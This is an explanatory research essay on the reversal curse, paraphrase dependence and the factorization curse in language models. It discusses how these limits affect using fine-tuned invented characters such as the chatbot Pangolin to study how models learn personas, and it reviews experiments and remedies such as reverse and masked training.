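# The reversal curse and paraphrase dependence in fine-tuned knowledge, and what they mean for planted characters

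## What are planted characters, and why does it matter how a model learns about them?

A planted character is an invented person or AI system whose traits researchers teach to a language model by training it on text they created. For example, they might invent a chatbot with a name and a peculiar habit, generate hundreds or thousands of passages describing it, train an existing model on them, and then look at what the model does with the character. The method matters to AI safety because of a common idea that an AI assistant such as Claude is itself a kind of character, assembled from the people, fictional figures and machines in the model's training text. Planted characters let researchers study on a small scale how text about a character turns into behaviour.

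It is less clear how faithful the small-scale version is. Facts that a model learns this way have two known weaknesses. The *reversal curse* means that a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when asked about B. *Paraphrase dependence* means that a model must be trained on many wordings of a fact before it can use the fact outside the trained wording. If a model's knowledge of Sherlock Holmes has neither weakness, an invented detective may be a poor substitute for him.

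### Learning by prediction

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which in fact came next gets a higher probability. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the quantity that training reduces is

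$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term concerns a token given the tokens before it. No term concerns a token given the tokens after it.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a web-scale corpus of books, news, code and forum threads. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset. Companies turn pretrained models into assistants by fine-tuning them on dialogues, usually followed by reinforcement learning, and call this whole stage post-training. Researchers who plant characters use fine-tuning to add facts to a model.

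Fine-tuning often uses the same objective as pretraining, which is to predict the next token. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, researchers described a fictional world, listed 11 key facts about it, and had GPT-4.1 write documents of 75 types for each fact, such as blog posts and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with next-token prediction on one pass through the documents. This is synthetic-document fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim or character as real. The scale is far smaller than in pretraining. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, which they then merged into the model, whereas pretraining sets all of a model's weights.

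The best-known planted character comes from Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. They invented a chatbot called Pangolin, a product of the equally fictitious company Latent AI, which answers every question in German. Suppose the fine-tuning text contains the sentence "Pangolin answers in German". Write A for the name and B for the habit. Training on that sentence raises P(B given A), the probability of "German" after "Pangolin answers in". A person who asks which chatbot answers in German wants P(A given B), which is a different number. Bayes' rule connects the two:

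$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose someone knows of 100 chatbots, encounters each equally often, and knows that ten of them, including Pangolin, answer in German. For this person, the probability that a chatbot answers in German given that it is Pangolin, P(B given A), is 1. The probability that a chatbot is Pangolin given that it answers in German, P(A given B), is 1 × 0.01 / 0.10, or one in ten. A low reverse probability is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it is suspicious if that probability doesn't rise at all. Before hearing of Pangolin, the person would have given that name a probability of zero, so one in ten is an increase. A coherent reasoner makes this increase automatically, but a language model might not, because it learns to predict what follows each particular context. Only experiments can show whether training on one order changes predictions in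 the other.

### Four uses of one fact

After fine-tuning, the question "does the model know that Pangolin answers in German?" can mean at least four different things, and a model can pass a test for one while failing a test for another.

| Use | What the prompt contains | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The opening words of the trained sentence | The model finishes the sentence |
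| Recall | A question in new words, such as which language Pangolin uses | The model produces the answer unaided |
| Recognition | A question together with several possible answers | The model picks the right one |
| Action | An ordinary question about the weather, put to Pangolin | The model replies in German |

A model can complete a text using only a memorised string. To test recall, a forward query gives the model the item that came earlier in the training text (Pangolin) and requires the later one (German), while a reverse query does the opposite.

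Recognizing a name in a list is easier than recalling it, both because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and because the options put the name into the prompt. A model that can get from "Pangolin" to "German" but not from "German" to "Pangolin" could in principle try each listed name and keep the one that fits. A good score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the model could have produced the name without the options.

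Acting on a description requires more than recalling it, because the model has to turn the description into behavior. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3-generation models and found that even the smallest learned to recall the descriptions under new prompts, given enough data, but improved much less at acting on them. Those models are old now, but the distinction still applies, because a study that reports only recall doesn't show whether the planted description affects anything else the model does.

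All four uses assume that the fact is stored in the model's weights. A fact can also be in the prompt, and it may be impossible to tell from the output alone which source the model used. Berglund and colleagues describe three ways a model could come to reply in German. If the prompt contains the instruction to answer in German, the model just follows it. If the prompt matches a training example word for word, the model can reproduce what it memorised. In the third case, the prompt asks only how Latent AI's assistant would respond to a question about the weather, without mentioning Pangolin or German. The model then has to combine two facts from separate training documents, that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, without writing out any intermediate steps. Using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning. Planted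 characters mostly serve to measure this ability, and *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, treats it as the reason synthetic-document fine-tuning works at all.

### Why invent a character

No one can list everything a pretraining corpus contains about Sherlock Holmes. If a model imitates Holmes well, it may be drawing on descriptions of him, thousands of lines of his dialogue, parodies, or earlier imitations by other models. In contrast, researchers know every sentence about Pangolin that the model was trained on.

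Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) used this control in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They planted Pangolin and two other fictitious chatbots in OpenAI's GPT-4o with 300 generated questions and answers per chatbot, and checked by hand that the data described the chatbots' habits but contained no examples of them. They then showed the model some typical replies and asked for its name and behaviour. It gave the right name for Pangolin but not for the other two. Control models without the planted descriptions could not do this, so the name must have come from the fine-tuning data. Running the same comparison for Holmes would require pretraining a second model on a corpus with every trace of him removed.

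Odd traits help for the same reason. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used stories about people who start talking about bees when told not to do something. If an assistant later does the same in an ordinary chat, the stories are the only plausible source. Planted politeness wouldn't show that the stories had an effect, since assistants are polite anyway.

Researchers control the text of the documents but not what a model learns from it. *Social Priors* cites evidence that models can adopt claims even from documents that mark those claims as false, and partly for that reason the study's documents state everything affirmatively.

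### The persona selection hypothesis

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, describe a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because persona and situation together predict the text. This suggests that a model would learn personas because a good guess about who is speaking makes the next token easier to predict.

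Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, which develops Claude. (They use "model" to mean a theory. "Persona selection hypothesis" avoids confusion with the language model.) In outline, they argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They don't claim the idea is new, since it had circulated for some years, but aim to state it precisely and collect the evidence.

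In its formal version *the persona selection model* consists of four claims. Pretraining gives the language model a distribution over personas, and with it many rival hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Post-training then works as evidence. When developers train on an input x and an output y, hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and hypotheses under which it would not lose weight. In symbols, with h for a hypothesis about the Assistant,

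$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can narrow it further in a conversation. Finally, the Assistant's traits are a key factor in how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues leave open whether other factors matter too, and they allow that post-training can teach skills that no pretraining persona had, such as the syntax for calling a software tool.

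Some of the evidence for the persona selection hypothesis comes from fine-tuning on data that seems to have little to do with character. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names may state that the United States has 38 states, as though it were answering in the nineteenth century. On this hypothesis, the bird names are evidence about who is speaking. But the supposed nineteenth-century speaker is a character learned in pretraining, and nobody can say which documents he came from.

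Pangolin fills part of that gap. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned only descriptions of Pangolin and then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. They say developers can shape a persona through demonstrations, as post-training does, but can also teach a model facts about the persona "in the same way that it learns knowledge about the world during pre-training".

Some evidence from planted characters fits the hypothesis less neatly. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories. Half were about helpful people who talk about bees when told not to do something, and half were about dismissive people who talk about crows. A second dataset swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the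 dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) made the Assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'. The model had evidently learned both habits, and the active persona determined which one it showed.

That much looks like selection. But the stories were in the third person and about human beings, so they gave no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and pretraining is unlikely to contain a persona who changes the subject to bees on hearing the word "don't". *Story Imprinting* therefore treats the results as a complication for the hypothesis and proposes that the model matches its internal state in the chat to the one it had in the stories. The characters also had a different name each time, so the experiment measures how the model acts and doesn't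 test whether it can recall a particular individual.

### The stand-in inference

Few people care about Pangolin for its own sake. They care about what it may reveal about the characters that pretraining puts into a model, which include villains, deceivers and hostile machines. Spelled out, the inference from one to the other goes roughly like this:

1. After fine-tuning on text about a planted character, a model behaves in way R when a prompt calls for that character.
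2. The model learned about its pretraining characters from text too, by the same next-token objective.
3. What a model learns about a character by that objective it can use in the same ways, whether the text came in pretraining or in fine-tuning.
4. Therefore the model will also behave in way R when a prompt calls for a suitably similar pretraining character.

Researchers measure R directly, and the shared objective is known, at least where the fine-tuning uses plain documents. The riskier assumption is that the stage of training makes no difference, because planting experiments rely on it without testing it. Berglund and colleagues noted that their datasets were small and artificial, and that a larger and more varied corpus could make out-of-context reasoning harder (there is more to search through) or easier (the model may fit the facts into a richer picture of the world). *Story Imprinting*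 presents the extension to real training only as speculation, and reports much weaker transfer in a base model, one without post-training, when the stories were mixed into pretraining-like data. Minder and colleagues found more direct grounds for doubting that the stage makes no difference. The same passages of moral reflection shifted a model's value priorities when spread throughout pretraining, but not when confined to its final phase.

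R can also be a failure, which makes the inference riskier. Suppose a model can describe Pangolin but cannot name it when asked which chatbot answers in German. A researcher might conclude that models in general cannot get from traits to a character, and hence that behaviour alone could never call up a persona from pretraining. If the failure comes from the way fine-tuning stores facts, that conclusion is wrong. Success is also hard to interpret, because the model that answered as Pangolin could do so only after seeing the description in hundreds of different wordings. Whether these limits make planted characters unlike pretraining characters depends on whether the reversal curse and paraphrase dependence are specific to fine-tuned facts or affect anything a model learns by predicting text.

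## What happens when a fine-tuned fact is asked about in reverse?

A model that learns a fact by fine-tuning almost never recalls it in the reverse order. Members of the Pangolin team noticed this while planting their chatbots. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) then tested it properly in *The Reversal Curse*, using invented celebrities instead of chatbots and fixing the order of every sentence.

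### Invented celebrities

For Experiment 1, GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions for three groups of 30 celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random. A typical training document is the single sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Documents about the first group always put the name before the description. Those about the second put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts hold in both directions. Each fact had 30 wordings per order, for a total of 3,600 documents.

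After fine-tuning, Berglund and colleagues questioned the models about the first two groups in wordings that the training data did not contain. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave an exactly correct answer this often:

| Order in the training text | Forward query | Reverse query |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The two forward scores differ partly because exact matching is harsher on descriptions, which a model can get right in slightly different words.

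The 96.7% accuracy also rules out the wording of the questions as the cause of the zeros. "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?" is a forward query because the training text put the composer's description before the name. The same kind of question about Daphne Barrington's film is a reverse query because the training text put her name first. The templates were identical, but the model gave the right name nearly every time for forward queries and never for reverse ones.

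### Is there a hidden trace of the reverse fact?

A model can score zero in the reverse direction and still have learned something about it, because exact matching checks only the model's top answer. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington" after her description from one in a million to one in a thousand. Some other name would still be the top answer, so the model would still score zero.

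Berglund and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities directly. For each name-first fact they gave the model the description *d* in ten different wordings and recorded the log-probability of the correct name *n*, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. They did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name $n_r$. If the model had picked up any association from description to name, then on average

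$$\log P(n \mid d) > \log P(n_r \mid d)$$

The random name is a good baseline because fine-tuning on a list of names may make all of them more likely in any context. Only a difference in likelihood between the correct name and the random one would show that the model connects this description with this person.

They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and neither of two statistical tests detected a difference between the log-probabilities of the correct name and a random one in any of the 12 runs. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, or roughly one chance in 35,000 against one in 29,000. The correct name had the higher average in only one of the 12 runs.

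This is a much stronger result than the zeros. Each description fits only one invented person, so a coherent reasoner who had learned the forward fact would raise the reverse probability close to 1. GPT-3 showed no measurable increase. Because 30 facts is a small sample, a single run could have missed a small increase. In one run the random name was about two and a half times as likely as the correct one, and even that difference was not statistically significant. A large increase, however, is very unlikely to have gone undetected in all 12 runs.

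### What failed to help

Berglund and colleagues tried hard to make reversal work, since a negative result is only as good as the attempts to overturn it. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero under all of these changes:

- *Model size.* The GPT-3 models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights.
- *Model family and training settings.* The researchers repeated the test on Meta's Llama-1 with 7 billion weights, and for both families tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes.
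- *More data.* With 100 facts per group and 100 wordings per fact, 40,000 documents in all, the smallest GPT-3 reached 99.9% on forward queries about description-first facts and 0.0% on reverse queries of both kinds.
- *Another way of fine-tuning.* Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights alone and instead trains a set of numbers that stand in front of the prompt. It produced no link from description to name either.

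The third group of celebrities, with facts in both orders, didn't help either. This is perhaps the most surprising failure, because those examples show the model exactly the pattern it is supposed to extend. Having only 30 examples doesn't seem to be the reason. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, 19,800 of them in both directions. On the remaining 200, which the model saw only forwards, reverse accuracy under ordinary next-token training was still near zero.

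In Experiment 3, Berglund and colleagues also changed the data from descriptions to questions and answers. One dataset contained instructions such as "Answer *question* with *answer*", for instance to answer a question about a favourite childhood book with *Charlotte's Web*. The other reversed the order: "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". Each dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included an example of the question followed by its answer, to help the model connect instructions with behaviour. They tested whether the model would follow the other 100 instructions when asked the questions.

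Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the instruction put the question before the answer, and less than 7% of the time when it put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the correct answers in the second case to luck, since a model that has memorised a set of answers will sometimes pick one that fits a question about books.

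Experiment 3 is closer than the celebrity experiment to the intended use of planted characters, because it tests action as well as recall. The order in which a sentence presents its information can therefore determine whether a model acts on that information, as well as whether it can repeat it.

### Reversing a fact that is in the prompt

The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, and failed only when they had to recall it from their weights. Berglund and colleagues tested whether the models could recognize that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and Uriah Hawthorne are the same person. After three worked examples, they put a statement into the prompt in one order and asked about it in the other. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of them.

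This control is rather easy, though, because the prompt contains only a handful of names and a model can do well by copying. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran a harder version on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They put the whole celebrity training set of 3,600 examples in the prompt and compared the result with the same model fine-tuned on those examples. For each description, they checked whether the model gave the correct name a higher probability than three wrong ones, without listing the four names as options in the prompt. Guessing would give 25%.

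The model was nearly perfect when the data was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it scored near zero, much worse than guessing. Lampinen and colleagues found that this happened because the fine-tuned model gave the highest probability to names it had learned to produce after a description, whatever the description was. GPT-3's zeros may have a similar cause, since its reverse accuracy was no better than if it had named random celebrities from the description-first group.

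On other data, putting the documents in the prompt still beat fine-tuning, but by less. One dataset consisted of 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten documents with different opening words. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the same sentence with "more". The unfamiliar words were probably part of the problem, because the model also did considerably worse with the data in the prompt when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. A smaller version of Gemini also made poorer use of long prompts, and on some tests did worse with the data in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

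Fine-tuning did best on a third dataset, made up of 2,200 short, loosely Wikipedia-style articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The facts mirrored the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives so that the model could not draw on pretraining. Here fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the dataset helped the model infer the reversed ones. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" and is asked what eagles are may also have read that eagles have wings, which hints that they are birds. If they are right, the curse is worst for isolated facts like those in the celebrity data, which has only one fact per person.

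### When is a reversal valid?

An obvious objection is that "B is A" often doesn't follow from "A is B". Eagles are birds, but most birds are not eagles. If femp are more dangerous than glon, then "glon are more dangerous than femp" is false. A model that swapped the terms freely would make a lot of mistakes.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) treat "A is B" as shorthand for a fact *A R B*, where *R* is some relation. If *R* has an inverse $R^{-1}$, a valid reverse query asks for *A* given *B* and $R^{-1}$. The inverse of "is more dangerous than" is "is less dangerous than", and the inverse of "is a type of" is "includes". They argue that if the learned fact doesn't support the reversed query, a model that answers it is over-reversing, and a model that fails to answer it isn't showing the reversal curse.

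Even a valid inverse may leave more than one right answer, as when Pangolin is one of ten chatbots that answer in German. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, exclude such cases by requiring a one-to-one relation. Each $a_i$ in one set has exactly one partner $b_i$ in the other, with

$$r_+(a_i) = b_i \quad\text{and}\quad r_-(b_i) = a_i$$

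where $r_+$ is the forward relation and $r_-$ its inverse, like "husband" and "wife". For relations of this kind it is fair to demand the exact answer. For the others, the sensible test is to compare probabilities, as Berglund and colleagues did, and not to count correct answers.

Their experiments hold up well against the objection. By design, each celebrity description fits only one person, so the reverse question has a single answer. Experiment 3 doesn't use "is", and its two kinds of instruction require the same behaviour. GPT-3 also reversed the same celebrity statements almost perfectly when they were in the prompt, which would be odd if it treated the inference as invalid. The objection is a good reason to distrust the slogan "A is B, B is A" and to check the relation in any new test, but it doesn't explain the zero scores.

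Berglund and colleagues raise a subtler objection to their own claim. Language models learn to predict what people write, not what is true, so a model might in some sense have drawn the inference without showing it in its output. They respond by stating the claim in terms of prediction. People often state the same fact in both orders, sometimes in the same document, so a good predictor that has read one order should assign a higher probability to the other than it did before. The log-probabilities show no sign of this increase.

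### Recognizing a name that the model cannot recall

The tests so far required the model to produce a name, or at least to rate it highly without seeing it. Multiple-choice questions give a strikingly different picture. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the two single-order groups of celebrities. They asked each question in an open form, and again with four options in the prompt. For open questions they scored how many words of the correct answer appeared in the reply, so a low score there can reflect a few shared words and not a correct answer. The ranges cover all six models:

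| Order in the training text | Question asks for | Open question | Multiple choice (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (forward) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name (forward) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Description (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

After name-first training, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they picked the right name from a list about as often as they picked the right description. After description-first training, they did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions in either direction, even on questions they could answer without options. For example, one fine-tuned model correctly answered that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but chose Leona Hargrove when given four names that included his.

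Two larger Llama models with 70 billion weights behaved the same way. The smaller models did too on invented books and their plots, where training text that put the title first corresponded to name-first text.

Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact they knew before choosing an answer. The recalled fact began with a name 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. This held even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only among the options. Unmodified chat models did the same in over 90% of cases when asked about real celebrities. Lin and colleagues use the term "thinking bias" for this tendency to start from the names when a question contains them.

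That explains both halves of the table. After name-first training, the model can recall a description for each name in the options and choose the name whose description fits. After description-first training, it can't do this, because it never learned to go from name to description. It could still recall the name from the description in the question, and it is unclear why it doesn't. Given Uriah Hawthorne and three other options, one model wrongly "recalled" that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece, and chose him.

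The bias is hard to remove. Lin and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the description-first data instead of 3, and scores stayed near chance. When they added multiple-choice questions and answers about other celebrities to the training data, the models improved only on those celebrities. Asking for the relevant fact first helped a little. With this change, three of the four models improved at choosing the right name for description-first facts, reaching between 42% and 48%, but the corresponding scores for name-first facts fell.

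Lin and colleagues take the success on name-first facts as a counterexample to the claim that models don't understand that A and B are the same. That seems too generous, since a model could find the right option by trying each listed name, without ever going from description to name. Lampinen and colleagues' result with Gemini fits this reading. They also compared four names per description, on data from the same source, but kept the names out of the prompt, and the score was near zero. The models and some training details differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that having the name in the prompt is what helps.

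### Models of 2025 and 2026

Models newer than GPT-3 and Llama-1 still show the effect after ordinary fine-tuning, at least the smaller ones that researchers have tested. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma-3, a 2025 model, on the invented celebrities. Half of the facts appeared in both orders. For the other half, which appeared in only one order, reverse accuracy was again near zero. Ma and colleagues report a near-zero success rate for a model with 1 billion weights trained on forward facts alone. Both groups could raise these scores by changing the training objective or the data.

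Jeon and colleagues provide the broadest replication. They fine-tuned three left-to-right models on facts about parents and children, on descriptions of people, and on T-REx, a dataset in which each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a description. Training ran for 150 passes over the data, with three repetitions. On T-REx the results were:

| Model | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 87.3% | 2.8% |
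| Qwen-2.5 7B | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 100.0% | 0.0% |

LLaMA-3.1 did best on one of the family tests, naming the right parent in 15.9% of cases after training on questions from parent to child. Qwen-3.5, the newest of the three, learned the family facts almost perfectly in the trained direction but scored between 1% and 3% in reverse.

None of these newer models has more than 8 billion weights. The evidence that size makes no difference comes from older models, namely the flat results across GPT-3 and the two 70-billion-weight Llama models. A frontier model of 2026 probably wouldn't escape the curse through size alone, but these experiments don't test one.

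Reasoning is a more plausible way around the reversal curse. A model that thinks at length before answering could create its own multiple-choice options by listing the celebrities it knows, then recall each one's description in the forward direction and stop at the one that fits. Jeon and colleagues included Qwen-3.5 to test whether a reasoning-oriented model does better, and conclude that such models don't automatically avoid the curse. But they capped answers at 32 tokens, which is too short for this kind of search, so the near-zero scores measure only direct recall.

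## Why does next-token training store a fact in one direction?

Next-token training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A but doesn't require it to predict A after B. This basic explanation of the reversal curse is correct but incomplete. Language models learn many things that no single training example requires, so a full explanation must also account for why learning to predict B after A does so little to help the model predict A after B.

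### Which words the model has to predict

Suppose a training document consists of the sentence "Pangolin answers in German", and treat each word as one token. The loss then has four terms, one per word:

| Word to predict | Words in view |
|---|---|
| Pangolin | none |
| answers | Pangolin |
| in | Pangolin answers |
| German | Pangolin answers in |

The model is trained to predict "Pangolin" only in the first term, where there is no preceding text. Training on that term makes "Pangolin" more likely as the first word of any document, whether or not it concerns German. A reverse query depends on a term that predicts "Pangolin" from context containing "German", and this sentence has no such term.

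Rewording the sentence doesn't help as long as the name stays in front. A longer document might help, because if it continues "Many users like Pangolin", the model has to predict the name after "German" has appeared. But the first "Pangolin" has appeared too, so the model can predict the second by copying the first, and may learn little about the connection with German.

The missing term can't be the whole explanation, because all of a model's predictions depend on the same weights, and a training step that improves one prediction may improve others. Write $L_{\text{fwd}}$ for the loss on the trained sentence and $L_{\text{rev}}$ for the loss on the reverse query. After a small training step of size η on the trained sentence, the reverse loss changes by approximately

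$$\Delta L_{\text{rev}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{fwd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{rev}}$$

The gradient ∇L lists how steeply a loss rises or falls with each weight. If the gradients for the forward and reverse sentences point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step on the forward sentence also improves the reverse prediction. The reversal curse means that, in practice, the reverse prediction improves too little to be useful.

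### Why the reverse prediction doesn't move

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain this by following the weights of very small models through training. In the simplest case, a model has one weight $W_{xy}$ for every ordered pair of tokens, which is the score it gives to y after x. It turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way:

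$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{W_{xy}}}{\sum_v e^{W_{xv}}}$$

The loss for predicting B after A is therefore

$$-\log P(B \mid A) = -W_{AB} + \log \sum_v e^{W_{Av}}$$

Every weight in this expression has A as its first index. A training step adds $\eta\,(1 - P(B \mid A))$ to $W_{AB}$ and lowers the scores of the other tokens after A. It leaves $W_{BA}$, the score of A after B, unchanged. Zhu and colleagues call this asymmetry of the weights a core reason for the reversal curse.

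Larger models represent each token as a vector, so an update for one token can also affect another. In such a model, training on the forward pair changes the reverse score only to the extent that the vectors for A and B overlap. Random vectors with many dimensions barely overlap, and Zhu and colleagues prove that in this case the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the reverse loss stays large. They prove a similar result for a simplified one-layer version of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The forward probability approaches 1, while the reverse probability never exceeds 1/M, the probability of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens. Both results hold even when the training data contain other pairs in both orders.

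The proofs assume that each name is a single token, and the transformer proof also assumes weights that start at zero, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained a 24-layer network on 200 pairs of symbols, 140 in both orders and 60 in only one. For those 60, the probability of the reverse answer stayed at or below chance. The scores inside the network were large for every trained direction and close to zero for the missing one. But this network was also trained from scratch, and a pretrained model's vectors are not random, so the theory applies only roughly to fine-tuning.

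The same method also predicts that a small model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate texts won't learn to go straight from A to C. In the Pangolin experiments, this is the step from Latent AI to German. A theorem about one layer can't show whether large models can make that step, which the experiments measure among other things.

Wang and Sun conjecture in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) that the curse comes from how models represent concepts. A model may represent Pangolin differently when it reads the name and when it is about to produce it, and may also mix up the representations of different concepts. This fits the asymmetry of the weights, since A as input and A as output share no weights in the toy model above. Wang and Sun designed networks that overcome the curse on their test task, but they acknowledge that the designs rely on being given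 the positions of the concepts in the text. One design also assumes that every name stands for a different concept, so a chatbot with two names would cause problems.

### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the failure without reference to any particular network. The probability of a two-token text can be written in two ways:

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) = P(x_2)\,P(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

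This is Bayes' rule rearranged. A language model learns only the left side, and nothing forces its predictions to agree with the right side. A text of D tokens has D! such factorizations, one for each order in which a model could predict its tokens. Kitouni and colleagues say a model has the factorization curse if predicting the tokens in some other order gives the text a different probability than predicting them in the training order.

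Almost any model would fail this test if it were applied literally, because it requires exact equality. The definition is more useful for predicting which remedies will work. Also training the model on its text with every token reversed isn't enough, because most names consist of several tokens and the model learns to produce them back to front. The answer to a reverse query needs the name in its normal order.

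Kitouni and colleagues tested this on pairs of invented multi-token strings. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy on forward queries and 0% on reverse ones, and adding text with its tokens in reverse order changed neither score. They also tried masked training, in which a model fills in blanked-out tokens using the context on both sides. Accuracy in both directions was about 20% when they blanked out a fixed share of the tokens, and 100% when they drew a new share at random for each example, anywhere from none of the text to all of it. Their explanation is that random shares train the model on every way of dividing a text into a known and an unknown part.

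The gains were much smaller on natural text. On passages and questions from Wikipedia, a small model trained with random-share masking answered 7.9% of reverse questions, compared with 4.3% for a next-token model of the same size. It did slightly worse on forward questions, at 11% compared with 14%. After fine-tuning, the larger pretrained model Mistral 7B answered 21% of forward questions and 5.2% of reverse questions, and its reverse score was about the same as before fine-tuning. Kitouni and colleagues conclude that the curse is "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective".

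### What each remedy adds

All the successful remedies make the model predict the earlier item in some context where ordinary training would not. They differ in the context. For the fact "Alice's husband is Bob", the training examples look roughly like this:

| Method | Training example | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | Alice's husband is Bob | Bob, with Alice in view |
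| Reverse training | Bob is husband Alice's | Alice, with Bob in view |
| Masked training | \_\_\_\_'s husband is Bob | Alice, with Bob in view |
| Identity Bridge | The wife of Alice's husband is Alice | Alice, with "wife" in view but not Bob |

Reverse training changes the data and keeps the next-token objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse, as if the reversed text were a second language. They compared several units of reversal. Reversing single tokens or words barely helped on the invented celebrities. Two other methods worked better: keeping names intact while reversing everything around them, and cutting the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversing only the order of the chunks. For Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, the reverse scores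 were:

| Fine-tuning | Name-first facts (asks for the name) | Description-first facts (asks for the description) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random chunks | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact doesn't help the model produce a description, because the description's words are still reversed. Random chunks are sometimes long enough to keep a whole description in order. Kitouni and colleagues' account would predict this difference, since the model must be trained to produce the missing item in its normal word order.

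Recall depends on the context a model sees in training as well as the target it learns to predict. Golovneva and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies that began with a person's name and then gave six details, such as the birth date. After reverse training with names intact, the model recalled 99% of full names from all six details, but none from the birth date alone. A reversed biography puts the name after all the details, so the model never has to predict it from just one. Random-share masking sometimes hides everything except the birth date, and on similar biographies Kitouni and colleagues reached 68% from the birth date alone. Training a model to name a character from a full description may therefore not teach it to name the character from a single trait.

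Reverse training gives slightly lower benchmark scores than using the same computation to train on more ordinary text. When Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights, the one reverse-trained with random chunks averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks. A model trained with the same computation on twice as much ordinary text averaged 49.4%, and one trained only forwards on the reverse-trained model's text averaged 47.5%.

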